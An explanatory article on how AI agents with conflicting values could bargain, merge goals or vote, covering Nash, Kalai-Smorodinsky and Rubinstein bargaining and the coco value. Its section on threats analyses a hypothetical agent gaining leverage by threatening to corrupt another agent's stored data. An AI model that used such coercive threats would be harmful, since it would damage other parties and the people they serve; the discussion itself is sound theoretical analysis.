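# How AI agents with conflicting values could bargain, merge their goals or vote, and what limits them

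## When do agents with conflicting values have something to agree on?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by making its own choices. It may book computing jobs, buy supplies or negotiate a contract for the firm that runs it. Agents that share an environment can have conflicting values, which means that they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Game theorists and economists have studied such conflicts since the 1940s, mostly among people, firms and states. Their mathematics also applies to programs whose preferences are sufficiently regular. Cooperative game theory deals with the agreements that such parties could make, and social choice theory deals with rules, such as votes, that turn many rankings into one decision.

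Conflict in this sense is usually partial. The mathematician John Nash's 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* is about two individuals whose interests are "neither completely opposed nor completely coincident". Finding out how much room for agreement they have requires a way to write down what each of them wants.

### Utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average weighted by probability, so a half chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a half chance of one with utility 0 has expected utility 5. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed assumptions under which such a function exists. The agent can compare any two prospects, including lotteries. Its ranking is transitive: if it prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to a bicycle, it prefers the Cadillac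 to the bicycle. Some lottery between the best and worst of three prospects is as good to the agent as the middle one. Replacing a prospect in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't change how good the agent considers the lottery.

These assumptions also let us measure utility. We assign the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

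The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because neither change affects which lottery has the higher expected utility. So if one agent's utility is 0.8 and another's is 0.5, this does not show that the first agent is better off or cares more. Judging whether a gain to one agent is larger or smaller than a gain to another is an interpersonal comparison, which needs a premise beyond the two agents' choices.

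### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Suppose that agents A and B can divide one unit of computing time. A's utility is its share, x, and B's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x). If they make no deal, neither gets any time and both have utility 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same numbers in a pie-cutting example. The square root makes B risk-averse. A quarter of the time gives B utility 0.5, so B values a guaranteed quarter as much as an even chance of getting the whole unit. A would need a guaranteed half to give up the same gamble.

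The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the agents could reach together. With A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the possible divisions form a curve that bulges outward from (0, 1), where B has the whole machine, to (1, 0), where A has it. If the agents may also leave some time idle, every point between the curve and the axes is also feasible. The curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes that no one can improve for one agent without making the other worse off.

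Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose the machine could run only one job, A's or B's, with no way to split the time. Apart from idleness, the only possible outcomes would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the agents could agree to toss a coin, which is worth 0.5 to each in expectation, and by loading the coin they could reach any point on the straight line between the two. The same method works for any two feasible points. Nash relied on lotteries when he assumed convexity, and he accepted that a fair bargain may therefore be an agreement to draw lots.

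The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, and Nash set each agent's zero at this point, so here it is (0, 0). Two agents have something to agree on when the feasible set contains a point that gives both of them more than the disagreement point.

Some pairs of agents have no outcome that both prefer to disagreement. In chess, one player loses whatever winning chances the other gains, and the same holds for every lottery over results. One player's utility is therefore a constant minus some positive multiple of the other's. On a graph of the two utilities, all outcomes, including disagreement, lie on one downward-sloping line. No move away from the disagreement point helps both players, so bargaining has no purpose.

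Agents sharing a machine have something to agree on, even though A always wants x higher and B always wants it lower, so they rank the divisions in exactly opposite order. Any division that gives each of them some time is better for both than an idle machine. Their different attitudes to risk create further room for agreement. Suppose that without a deal, the whole machine went to whichever agent's request arrived first, with each equally likely to be first. The disagreement point would be (0.5, 0.5). A deal with x = 0.6 yields about (0.6, 0.63), so both agents should take it.

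### Trading across issues

Agents can gain more when they have more than one thing to divide and value those things differently. Suppose two other agents, C and D, share processor time and memory. C gives time a weight of 0.8 and memory 0.2, D does the reverse, and each agent's utility is the weighted sum of its shares. Splitting both resources equally gives each agent a utility of 0.5. If C takes all the time and D takes all the memory, each gets 0.8. If C and D had the same weights, their utilities would add up to 1 however they divided the resources, so no exchange could help both.

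Nash used a barter problem with nine goods to make a similar point. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill's total utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5.

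In this exchange, the ball goes to Jack although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Bill gains so much from the pen, toy and knife that he will give up the ball at a loss to get them. With money, he wouldn't need to. Utility is transferable when agents can pay each other in something that all value at the same rate. If a dollar were worth one unit of utility to both men, Bill could keep the ball, trade the book for the pen, toy and knife, and pay Jack the rest in cash. The joint gain would rise from 17 to 18. Under Nash's theory, the two would split this gain equally, so Bill would pay Jack $9 and each would end up 9 ahead. Transferable utility makes bargaining much simpler, since the agents can first maximise the total and then argue only about payments. It also builds in an interpersonal comparison of utility, with money as the common measure.

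Agents may not realize at first that they are dealing with several issues. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. Each sees only a choice between splitting the fruit and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni call this process value refinement. An agent distinguishes different ways of carrying out an option it had treated as one thing, and works out how much it values each.

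London and Mohseni's theorem on bargaining starts with two agents in symmetric positions who divide a single resource. Refinement reveals two components that they can allocate separately. Each agent gives the components its own weights, which sum to 1 and which it doesn't know beforehand. London and Mohseni require each agent's present valuation to equal the valuation it expects to hold after reflection, which rules out any gain from merely hoping that the fruit will prove better than it looked. They conclude that if there is some chance the weights will differ, refinement strictly raises both agents' expected utility, provided that the outcome in each case is Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over disagreement. The benefit grows as the two agents' weights become more negatively correlated. With fully complementary weights, where one agent cares only for the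 seeds and the other only for the rind, the frontier expands from a line to the corner of a square, and each agent's utility rises from 1/2 to 1.

London and Mohseni are right that when the weights differ, some reallocation improves on the even split for both agents, and that it works by giving more of each component to the agent that cares relatively more about it. Their further claim, that both agents get part of the gain, rests on a weaker step. The proof assumes that an agent's payoff under Nash's solution never falls when the feasible set grows, but in general it can. In a feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), the product of utilities is largest at (0.75, 0.75). If the set expands to have corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1), it still contains every earlier point, but the product is now largest at (1, 0.7), so the second agent's payoff falls from 0.75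 to 0.7. Even when neither agent loses, one can get the whole gain. Suppose C cares only about time and D cares equally about time and memory, with utilities again simple weighted sums. Nash's solution gives C all the time and D all the memory, which doubles C's utility to 1 but leaves D at 0.5, the same as under the even split.

Reflection does not help in every conflict either. London and Mohseni have a companion result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but it does not cover players who are certain that the game would still be zero-sum if it were described in more detail. Chess and poker players have that certainty, though parties to a trade or a diplomatic quarrel seldom do.

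### Frontier points and weights

If the feasible set is convex, every point on its Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, where each utility is multiplied by a weight before being added. This connects bargaining to a different way of settling a conflict, merging the agents' goals into one weighted sum and maximising it.

This is easy to see on the plot for A and B, where all points with the same value of "A's utility plus k times B's utility" lie on a straight falling line, and a larger k makes the line flatter. As the line slides outward, the last point of the feasible set it touches has the highest weighted sum. Since the frontier never dents inward, one can reach any point on it by tilting the line to match the frontier's slope there. If the frontier did have a dent, the line would touch only the edges of the dent and miss the points inside, but lotteries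 fill in such dents.

On the frontier, A's utility is 1 − b², where b is B's utility. The weighted sum is 1 − b² + kb, which is largest at b = k/2.

| A's share x | A's utility | B's utility | Weight k on B (A's weight is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit of B's utility function is arbitrary, so setting k = 1 doesn't necessarily treat A and B equally. Doubling all of B's utility numbers leaves B's preferences unchanged, but the allocation that maximises the plain sum changes from three quarters of the machine for A to the whole machine for B. Weights are therefore meaningful only together with the units they multiply, and calling a pair of weights fair requires an interpersonal comparison of utility.

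The match between points and weights is also less exact than it looks in the table. At a corner of the frontier, many values of k give the same point. For example, C and D's outcome (0.8, 0.8) maximises the weighted sum for every k from 1/4 to 4. Along a straight stretch, every point maximises the weighted sum for the same k. The frontier is straight when two agents' utilities are their shares of a single resource, and with equal weights every division then gives the same weighted sum.

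### Three ways to settle

Agents with something to agree on can bargain. Each keeps its own goal, and both must consent to an outcome, so neither will accept less than its disagreement utility. They then have to choose a point on the frontier, and their interests conflict over which one.

They can instead merge their goals by handing the decision to one system that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The geometry above makes this a serious alternative to bargaining, because for any efficient deal A and B might have struck, some pair of weights would lead the merged system to a point just as good for both, at least where the frontier is curved. If they had agreed on x = 0.36, a system with weights 1 and 1.6 would choose the same division.

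The agents can also vote, or use another rule that turns their rankings into a decision. Rankings have no units, so the problem of comparing utilities does not arise in the same form. But most voting rules ignore how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, which is the information that let C and D trade. A vote over divisions would not help A and B, because their two ballots would cancel out. Voting is more useful in larger groups. Neither voting nor a merged goal with badly chosen weights guarantees that each participant does better than it would have done alone, so agents that are free to leave may refuse both.

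All three routes depend on stable preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no utility function, and one whose ranking changes with the wording of the question has no fixed place on the plot. Value refinement, as London and Mohseni describe it, is less of a problem because the agent is spelling out commitments it already holds. Whether current AI models have stable enough preferences for any of the three routes is an empirical question.

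Bargaining in Nash's sense requires more. *The Bargaining Problem* assumes that the two parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* also assumes that their agreement is enforceable. If A is to run its jobs in the morning and B in the afternoon, A gains nothing by stopping at noon. Unless something compels A to hand over the machine, B has reason to refuse the deal at the outset, which leaves both at (0, 0) even though they know of an outcome that is better for both.

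## Which agreement should two agents choose?

Even if A and B can enforce any division of the machine, they still have to pick one. Efficiency doesn't narrow the choice, since every division of the whole machine lies on the Pareto frontier. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every feasible set and disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that such a rule can predict what rational agents will settle on, which is how Nash understood his own rule, or recommend a compromise, as an arbitrator would. An axiom that suits one of these purposes may suit the other badly.

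### Nash's axioms

Nash did not begin with a formula. He listed conditions that a solution should meet and proved that exactly one rule meets them all.

Pareto optimality requires the solution to lie on the Pareto frontier. If another feasible outcome were better for both agents, they would have reason to keep bargaining.

Symmetry requires the solution to give the agents equal utilities when nothing in the problem distinguishes them. This is the case when the plot of feasible utilities looks the same after the agents swap axes, and disagreement leaves them with equal utilities. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill.

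Scale invariance requires the agreement to stay the same when we change the unit or the zero point of an agent's utility function. Nash built this condition into his treatment of utility, while later authors list it as a separate axiom.

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, agents who would choose an outcome from a large feasible set must choose it again if the set shrinks but still contains that outcome. Nash argued that two agents who would settle on the outcome in the large set should also be willing to make the weaker promise to ignore everything outside the smaller set. Once they have promised that, they are bargaining over only the smaller set, so they should choose the same outcome there.

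Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over disagreement. For A and B the product is x√(1 − x), which peaks at x = 2/3. A's utility is then 0.667 and B's is 0.577.

The product rule meets these conditions. An outcome that is better for both agents has a larger product. Changing the unit of one agent's utility multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same outcome still has the largest product. In a convex set only one point maximises the product, and if the set is also symmetric, that point must give both agents equal utility, since otherwise its mirror image would be a second maximum. Removing other outcomes doesn't change which one has the largest product.

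The harder part is to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Take any rule that satisfies them and apply it to A and B. Scale invariance lets us multiply A's utilities by 3/2 and B's by √3, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1).

No feasible point now has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would put the whole segment between it and (1, 1) in the feasible set. A short step from (1, 1) along that segment would change the utilities by small amounts p and q with p + q > 0. The product would become (1 + p)(1 + q) = 1 + p + q + pq. For a short enough step, pq is negligible next to p + q, so the product would exceed 1, which contradicts (1, 1) having the largest product.

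So the feasible set fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so the rule must pick a point there with equal utilities, and by Pareto optimality that point is (1, 1). The feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule picks the same point from that smaller set. Undoing the rescaling gives x = 2/3. The argument doesn't use B's square root, and it works for any two-agent problem with a convex feasible set.

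If we drop symmetry and keep the other axioms, we get what Kıbrıs calls the weighted Nash rules. They raise A's gain to the power p and B's gain to the power 1 − p before multiplying, where p is A's share of the bargaining power. For this machine, A's share becomes 2p/(1 + p), so A would get 0.8 if it had two thirds of the bargaining power.

### Three rivals

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different list of four axioms also singles out one solution. An agent's aspiration is the most utility it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility. Their rule moves both agents the same fraction of the way from disagreement to aspiration, and makes that fraction as large as the feasible set permits. A and B both have an aspiration of 1, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x), which gives A a share of 0.618.

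The Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms keep Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replace independence with individual monotonicity. This means that if the feasible set grows and the other agent's aspiration stays the same, an agent must not end up worse off. Nash's solution violates this axiom. In the counterexample to London and Mohseni's proof, the second agent's utility fell from 0.75 to 0.7 when the feasible set grew. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would raise both agents' utilities to 0.769.

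The uniqueness proof starts with a small feasible set and enlarges it, whereas Nash's starts with a large set and shrinks it. After rescaling the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and both aspirations are 1, let (k, k) be the frontier point with equal utilities. The figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms picks (k, k) there. The full feasible set contains this figure and has the same aspirations, so the axioms require that each agent still get at least k. Since (k, k) is on the frontier, neither agent can get more than k without the other getting less, so the rule must pick (k, k) in the full set too.

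Kalai's 1977 egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. It also puts A's share at 0.618, because A and B happen to have the same aspiration. As Kıbrıs explains, it is the only symmetric and (at least weakly) efficient rule that ignores shifts in the zero point of utility and satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that expanding the feasible set never hurts either agent. The proof is like the previous one, but uses a square instead of the four-cornered figure. The square's top corner is the equal-gain point (e, e), which symmetry and efficiency make the solution for the square. Strong monotonicity then extends this answer to the full set.

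The egalitarian solution is strongly monotonic but not scale-invariant. It is the only rule that satisfies Kalai's axioms, so no symmetric and efficient rule can have both properties. Without symmetry, a dictatorial rule that always gives one agent the entire gain has both. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* shows that a symmetric rule can also have both if the problem lets the payoffs from disagreement depend on who ended the talks.

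The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of utilities, x + √(1 − x), which gives A three quarters of the machine. It satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence, but it depends on how each agent's utility is scaled and violates even weak forms of monotonicity.

The table gives A's share under each rule in the original problem and after two changes.

| Solution | Original problem | B's utility scale doubled | A gets 0.3 without a deal |
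|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.733 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.775 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the last column, A can rent time worth 0.3 from someone else if the talks fail. Nash's solution now maximises (x − 0.3)√(1 − x), so A's share rises by a tenth of the machine. The disagreement point doesn't affect which outcome maximises the sum. If B's scale were doubled as well, maximising the sum would still give A nothing, and A would do better by walking away. Kıbrıs notes that this can be fixed by maximising only over outcomes that neither agent would refuse. Under the other three rules, an agent with a better fallback gets a better deal, so agents have a reason to use threats to shift the disagreement point.

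Nash's 0.667 lies between the egalitarian 0.618 and the utilitarian 0.75, and with two agents Nash's solution always falls between the other two. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, traces this to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one whose outcome is both egalitarian and utilitarian under some rescaling of the utilities. The proof of Nash's theorem used such a rescaling. Multiplying A's utilities by 3/2 and B's by √3 moves Nash's outcome to (1, 1), where the agents' utilities are equal and their sum is largest.

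Rachmilevitch also gives a test for whether Nash's solution is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian one. The test uses the ratio of marginal utility to utility, which is the same for both agents at Nash's solution. If the ratio is below 1, Nash's solution lies on the utilitarian side of a midpoint that he defines, and if it is above 1, on the egalitarian side. For A and B the ratio is 1.5 and the midpoint is about 0.68, so Nash's solution is closer to the egalitarian one.

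The pattern can fail with three agents. Suppose three agents divide one unit of a resource and get utilities of 3, 2 and 1 per unit. The second agent's utility is 0.667 under Nash's solution, 0.545 under the egalitarian solution, and 0 under the solution that maximizes the sum of utilities.

### Should options that nobody chose matter?

Suppose the machine's owner forbids B to use more than 40% of the time. Nash's solution doesn't change, since it gave B only a third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts B's share from 38.2% to 23.4%, even though the new rule still permits 38.2%, because B's aspiration drops from 1 to √0.4, or about 0.63.

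This looks arbitrary to defenders of independence, because B loses a large part of its allocation to a ban on divisions that the agents weren't going to choose. Critics think B's share should be allowed to fall. The economist William Thomson, quoted in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025), asked of a loss of options skewed against one agent, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" On this view, B's chance of getting the whole machine partly justified its share, so B has a weaker claim once that chance has gone.

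I would expect an arbitrator to find this more persuasive than a negotiator would.

An arbitrator weighs each side's claims, which may include the loss of an outcome that one side had hoped for, but a negotiator cares only about offers that the other side might accept.

Nakada and Nakamura relax a different part of independence. They let a solution choose several outcomes at once, which splits the axiom into two requirements. First, when the feasible set shrinks, any chosen outcome that is still feasible must still be chosen. Second, when the set grows and one of the old choices is still chosen, all the old choices must still be chosen. Thomson's objection is about shrinking sets, but Nakada and Nakamura keep the first requirement and relax the second.

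Their example has an equal outcome E with low utilities and an unequal outcome U with a high total utility. A group might find both acceptable because it can't rank equality against total utility. If a new outcome E′ is then added that is better than E for everyone, the group could sensibly choose U and E′ and drop E, but the original axiom forbids this.

With the weaker demand and the other standard axioms, Nakada and Nakamura obtain a family of "coarse" Nash solutions. Each one picks a set of outcomes that always includes the choice of some weighted Nash rule. If the coarse solution treats the agents alike, the set includes Nash's own solution. One member of the family counts an outcome as better only if everyone gains or the product of gains rises by more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 5%, it allows any x from about 0.54 to 0.78, and A and B still have to pick one. That range contains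 the answers of all four solutions to the original problem, so those answers are nearly tied by Nash's own measure.

Another proposal deals with Thomson's complaint more directly. Nakada and Nakamura report that Nakamura has studied a version of independence that applies only when each agent's maximum utility is the same in both problems. The owner's ban lowers B's maximum, so this version does not apply and B's share can fall.

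### Risk aversion, need and intensity

If B's utility were its share, Nash's solution would split the machine evenly. Because B is risk-averse, it loses a sixth of the machine, even though the final division involves no gamble. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B loses less, about 12% of the machine. Kıbrıs reports a general theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under either solution, an agent does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

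This makes sense as a prediction, because talks can collapse and an agent that is very averse to ending up with nothing will concede more to avoid it. It is much harder to defend as a recommendation, because an arbitrator who can impose a division removes the risk that would make B concede. The penalty also gives B a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than it is.

A related worry is that scale-invariant solutions can't account for something mattering more to one agent than to the other. Suppose B schedules hospital operations and A renders holiday videos. We might double B's utilities to record that the time matters more to B, but Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would still give the same agreements. The standard reply is that the unit of B's utility function is arbitrary, so B could just as well claim a factor of ten.

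That reply shows only that the evidence of B's importance has to come from somewhere other than B's choices, not that such evidence is irrelevant. Kıbrıs mentions a broader criticism of the framework, that two negotiations with the same plot of utilities must have the same solution, however different they are otherwise. A negotiation over medicine would be settled the same way as one over toys if their plots matched.

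Giving up scale invariance lets a rule respond to how much the agents care, but it doesn't settle how the rule should respond. If we double B's scale, the egalitarian solution moves time from B to A, because B now needs less time to reach any given utility. Maximizing the sum of utilities instead gives B all the time, because B gets more utility from it.

Need can also make an agent more averse to risk, and Nash's solution then has the unwelcome effect of giving it less. An agent that must come away with something will often accept a small guaranteed amount over a gamble with a much higher average.

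### Alternating offers

The axioms describe an agreement but not how the agents reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process in 1982. In his model, A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or makes the next proposal. The two take turns until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies both agents' utilities by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1.

Rubinstein looked for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each agent's plan is the best response to the other's from every point in the game onward. This rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out. Kıbrıs reports that the game has exactly one such equilibrium, in which the responder accepts the first proposal.

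Let x₁ be A's share when A proposes, and x₂ be A's share when B proposes. A offers B just enough that B gains nothing by refusing, so √(1 − x₁) = δ√(1 − x₂). B does the same to A, so x₂ = δx₁. Together these give x₁ = (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²). With δ = 0.5, A gets 0.857 of the machine, largely because it moves first. With δ = 0.9 it gets 0.701, and with δ = 0.99 it gets 0.670. As δ approaches 1, A's share approaches Nash's 2/3.

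By the two equations, A's utility at x₂ is δ times its utility at x₁, and B's utility at x₁ is δ times its utility at x₂. The product of the two agents' utilities is therefore the same at both proposals, so the proposals lie on opposite sides of the point where that product peaks. As the agents become more patient, the proposals move closer together, so both approach that point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky established the general result in 1986.

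The equations have a unique solution only if delay causes some loss. When δ = 1, they require only that the two proposals be the same, so any division satisfies them.

When one agent is more patient than the other, bargaining leads to a weighted Nash rule. If B's utility decays twice as fast as A's, A's share approaches 0.8, the share the weighted rule gives an agent with two thirds of the bargaining power.

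In this game, the effect of A's fallback of 0.3 also depends on how the talks can end. If each refusal carries a small chance that the talks collapse and A has to rent time elsewhere, that risk replaces delay as the reason to settle, and A's share approaches 0.767, as in the table. If A can instead quit whenever it likes and take the 0.3, the fallback changes nothing when both agents are patient. A can expect about 0.667 by staying, so its threat to quit isn't credible. Anyone applying Nash's formula therefore first needs to know whether the agents settle to avoid a breakdown or to avoid delay.

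In what they call the Nash program, economists try to derive axiomatic solutions from games with explicit moves. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) traces the program to Nash's 1953 paper and argues that it still has important directions to explore. Rubinstein's game supports Nash's solution without relying on the independence axiom. It also gives the same result as the axiom for the 40% limit on B, since patient agents would never propose a division that the limit rules out. But this support depends on the bargaining procedure. Kıbrıs cites a different game, designed by Hervé Moulin, whose equilibrium is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

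### When nobody can read the utilities

All four solutions require numbers that a mediator may not have. In the mildest case, the mediator knows something about the agents' preferences and fallbacks but doesn't know the Pareto frontier. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a generative model to propose utilities for both agents from such information. In the last steps of generation, their method pushes the proposal away from outcomes that an agent would refuse and towards a larger product of gains. Its success depends heavily on the data. It reached 99.45% of Nash efficiency on synthetic problems, but 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations.

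In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator that can find out only the direction in which each agent would most like to change the current proposal. People and language models may be unable to put numbers on their preferences, or may prefer to keep those numbers private.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no procedure limited to such directions can find Nash's solution, or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in every standard problem. With the machine, for example, A always wants x to be higher and B always wants it to be lower, whether B's utility is √(1 − x) or 1 − x. Nash's solution is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, but the mediator can't tell which case it is because the directions are the same in both. Questions about lotteries would distinguish the two cases, but this mediator can't ask them.

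A different formula for combining utilities can't solve the problem either. Suppose the frontier is the line a + b = 1, where a is A's utility and b is B's. Replace a with a² and b with 1 − (1 − b)². Both agents still rank sure outcomes the same way, and the frontier is still the same line, but the outcome that was at (0.5, 0.5) is now at (0.25, 0.75). A rule that uses only the plot of utilities must pick the same point as before. If the rule also depends only on the agents' rankings, that point must represent the same outcome as before. Only the two ends of this frontier meet both requirements, and each gives one agent everything.

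Gupta and colleagues therefore work with the decision itself, such as the division of time, rather than the plot of utilities. Their procedure, DiBS, starts from a proposal and repeatedly adjusts it. Each agent pulls the proposal towards its favourite outcome with a force equal to the distance between the two, and the process stops when the pulls cancel out. A pulls towards x = 1 with force 1 − x and B pulls towards x = 0 with force x, so they balance at an even split. If both pulls always had the same force, they would cancel everywhere, and the process would stop wherever it began.

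Rescaling the agents' utilities doesn't change the answer DiBS gives, as long as each agent's rankings stay the same. DiBS treats agents symmetrically, and it satisfies independence if the process has only one stopping point. Every stopping point meets a necessary condition for Pareto optimality. That condition is also sufficient when the agents' costs (their negated utilities) are smooth and strictly convex. Gupta and colleagues prove that the process converges under somewhat stronger assumptions.

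Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS on ten simulated agents that had to arrange themselves on a plane. The odd-numbered and even-numbered agents preferred to keep apart. DiBS, Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution all produced balanced formations. They then distorted the odd-numbered agents' costs without changing their rankings. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifted in favour of those agents, while DiBS still gave a balanced result.

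In a second test, a mediator chose a stock portfolio for ten investors and estimated their preferred directions from yes-or-no comparisons. With more comparisons, the result came closer to the portfolio that exact directions would give, and portfolios with more stocks needed more comparisons. Even with very few comparisons, the median result was closer to that portfolio than the starting portfolio was, though this is a weak test.

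DiBS avoids one arbitrary choice of units but depends on another, because it measures distances between decisions. If the mediator described each division by x² instead of x, the pulls would balance at x² = 1/2, and A would get 0.707 of the machine. Some decisions have a natural measure, such as positions on a plane, but often they don't. DiBS also ignores the disagreement point. If A could get 0.6 of a unit elsewhere, DiBS would still propose an even split, and A would turn it down.

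## Should a deal reflect the harm each agent could do?

An agent with a better fallback gets a better deal, as A did when it could rent time worth 0.3 elsewhere. An agent can also get a better deal by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose B can corrupt A's stored data if the talks fail, which would lower A's payoff by 0.3 and leave B's unchanged. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−0.3, 0), and A's share of the machine under Nash's solution falls from 0.667 to 0.567, so B gains a tenth of the machine without corrupting the data.

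### Choosing a threat

*The Bargaining Problem* took the disagreement point as given. In a 1953 paper, Nash extended the theory to include threats. Each agent first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and Nash's solution then picks the deal. Agents choose threats only for their effect on the deal, and they never carry them out if they reach a deal.

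A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the agent that makes it. Consider the straight line from Nash's outcome for the machine, (0.667, 0.577), down through (0, 0) and beyond. Every disagreement point on that line leads to the same deal, and along it B loses 0.866 for each unit that A loses. So a threat that would lower A's payoff by 0.3 improves B's deal as long as it would lower B's own payoff by less than 0.26.

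Once the talks had failed, though, B would have no reason to hurt A if doing so left B even slightly worse off. If A expects B to back down, the threat is worthless. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes a definition by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that addresses this problem by letting each player in bargaining with variable threats commit itself to a retaliatory strategy. Under Nash's model, agents therefore gain from being able to do harm and to commit themselves to doing it.

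### The coco value

The effect of threats on a deal is easier to calculate when utility is transferable, so that agents can pay each other in money. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) points out that the major bargaining solutions all split the gain over disagreement equally in that case.

Let V be the largest joint payoff, and let a and b be the payoffs to A and B if they carry out their threats. If they split the gain from a deal equally, A gets a + (V − a − b)/2 = V/2 + (a − b)/2. Since the agents can't change V, A chooses its threat to maximize a − b, and B chooses its threat to minimize it. This is a zero-sum game, and every such game with finitely many options has a single value that each side can secure whatever the other does.

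Kalai and Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Each agent gets half the largest joint payoff, plus or minus the value of a zero-sum game played for half the difference between their payoffs.

For example, suppose A and B bargain over something they both value in dollars. B chooses one of two options, and A can only offer to pay B. The third row of the table shows a harmful option that B might acquire later.

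| B's option | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff | Half of A's payoff minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's favourite | 10 | 40 | 50 | −15 |
| Best jointly | 50 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Harmful | −60 | 35 | −25 | −47.5 |

With only the first two options, half the largest joint payoff is 40. In the zero-sum game, B picks its favourite, which is worth −15 to A. The coco value is therefore 40 − 15 = 25 for A and 40 + 15 = 55 for B. To carry out the deal, B chooses the jointly best option and A pays B $25.

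The harmful option changes the value of the zero-sum game to −47.5, so A gets −7.5 and B gets 87.5. B still chooses the jointly best option, but A now pays $57.50 and ends up worse off than if B had done what it liked best.

Compared with B's favourite option, the harmful option would leave A worse off by 70 and B by 5. B's gain of 32.5 is half the difference between those losses. If carrying out a threat would not hurt the agent making it, that agent gains half the damage the threat would do. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor gives the example of an option that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Merely having that option lets its owner demand $500.

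Under the coco value, an agent gains nothing from a threat that would hurt it more than its target. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which only one player has a choice, and both players get 2 if that player cooperates. When that player can cut the other's payoff to 0 without lowering its own, the coco value gives it 3 and the other player 1. When doing so would lower its own payoff far more than the other's, both get 2. Kalai and Kalai call only the first threat credible. This standard is weaker than the one in Rubinstein's game, which excluded threats that an agent wouldn't carry out. B's harmful option counts as credible here, although B would rather have 40 than 35 once the talks had failed.

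Kalai and Kalai also designed a procedure that leads to these payoffs without harming anyone. Each agent says whether it will take part and commits to an action. An agent that agrees to take part keeps its action in a sealed envelope. If either agent refuses, both carry out their committed actions. If both take part, they choose the jointly best actions, and the envelopes determine only who pays whom. Taking part is an equilibrium, and it yields the coco value. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to refuse and then play an ordinary equilibrium of the original game. In our example, A would then get 10 instead of −7.5, so A would prefer that nobody used the procedure.

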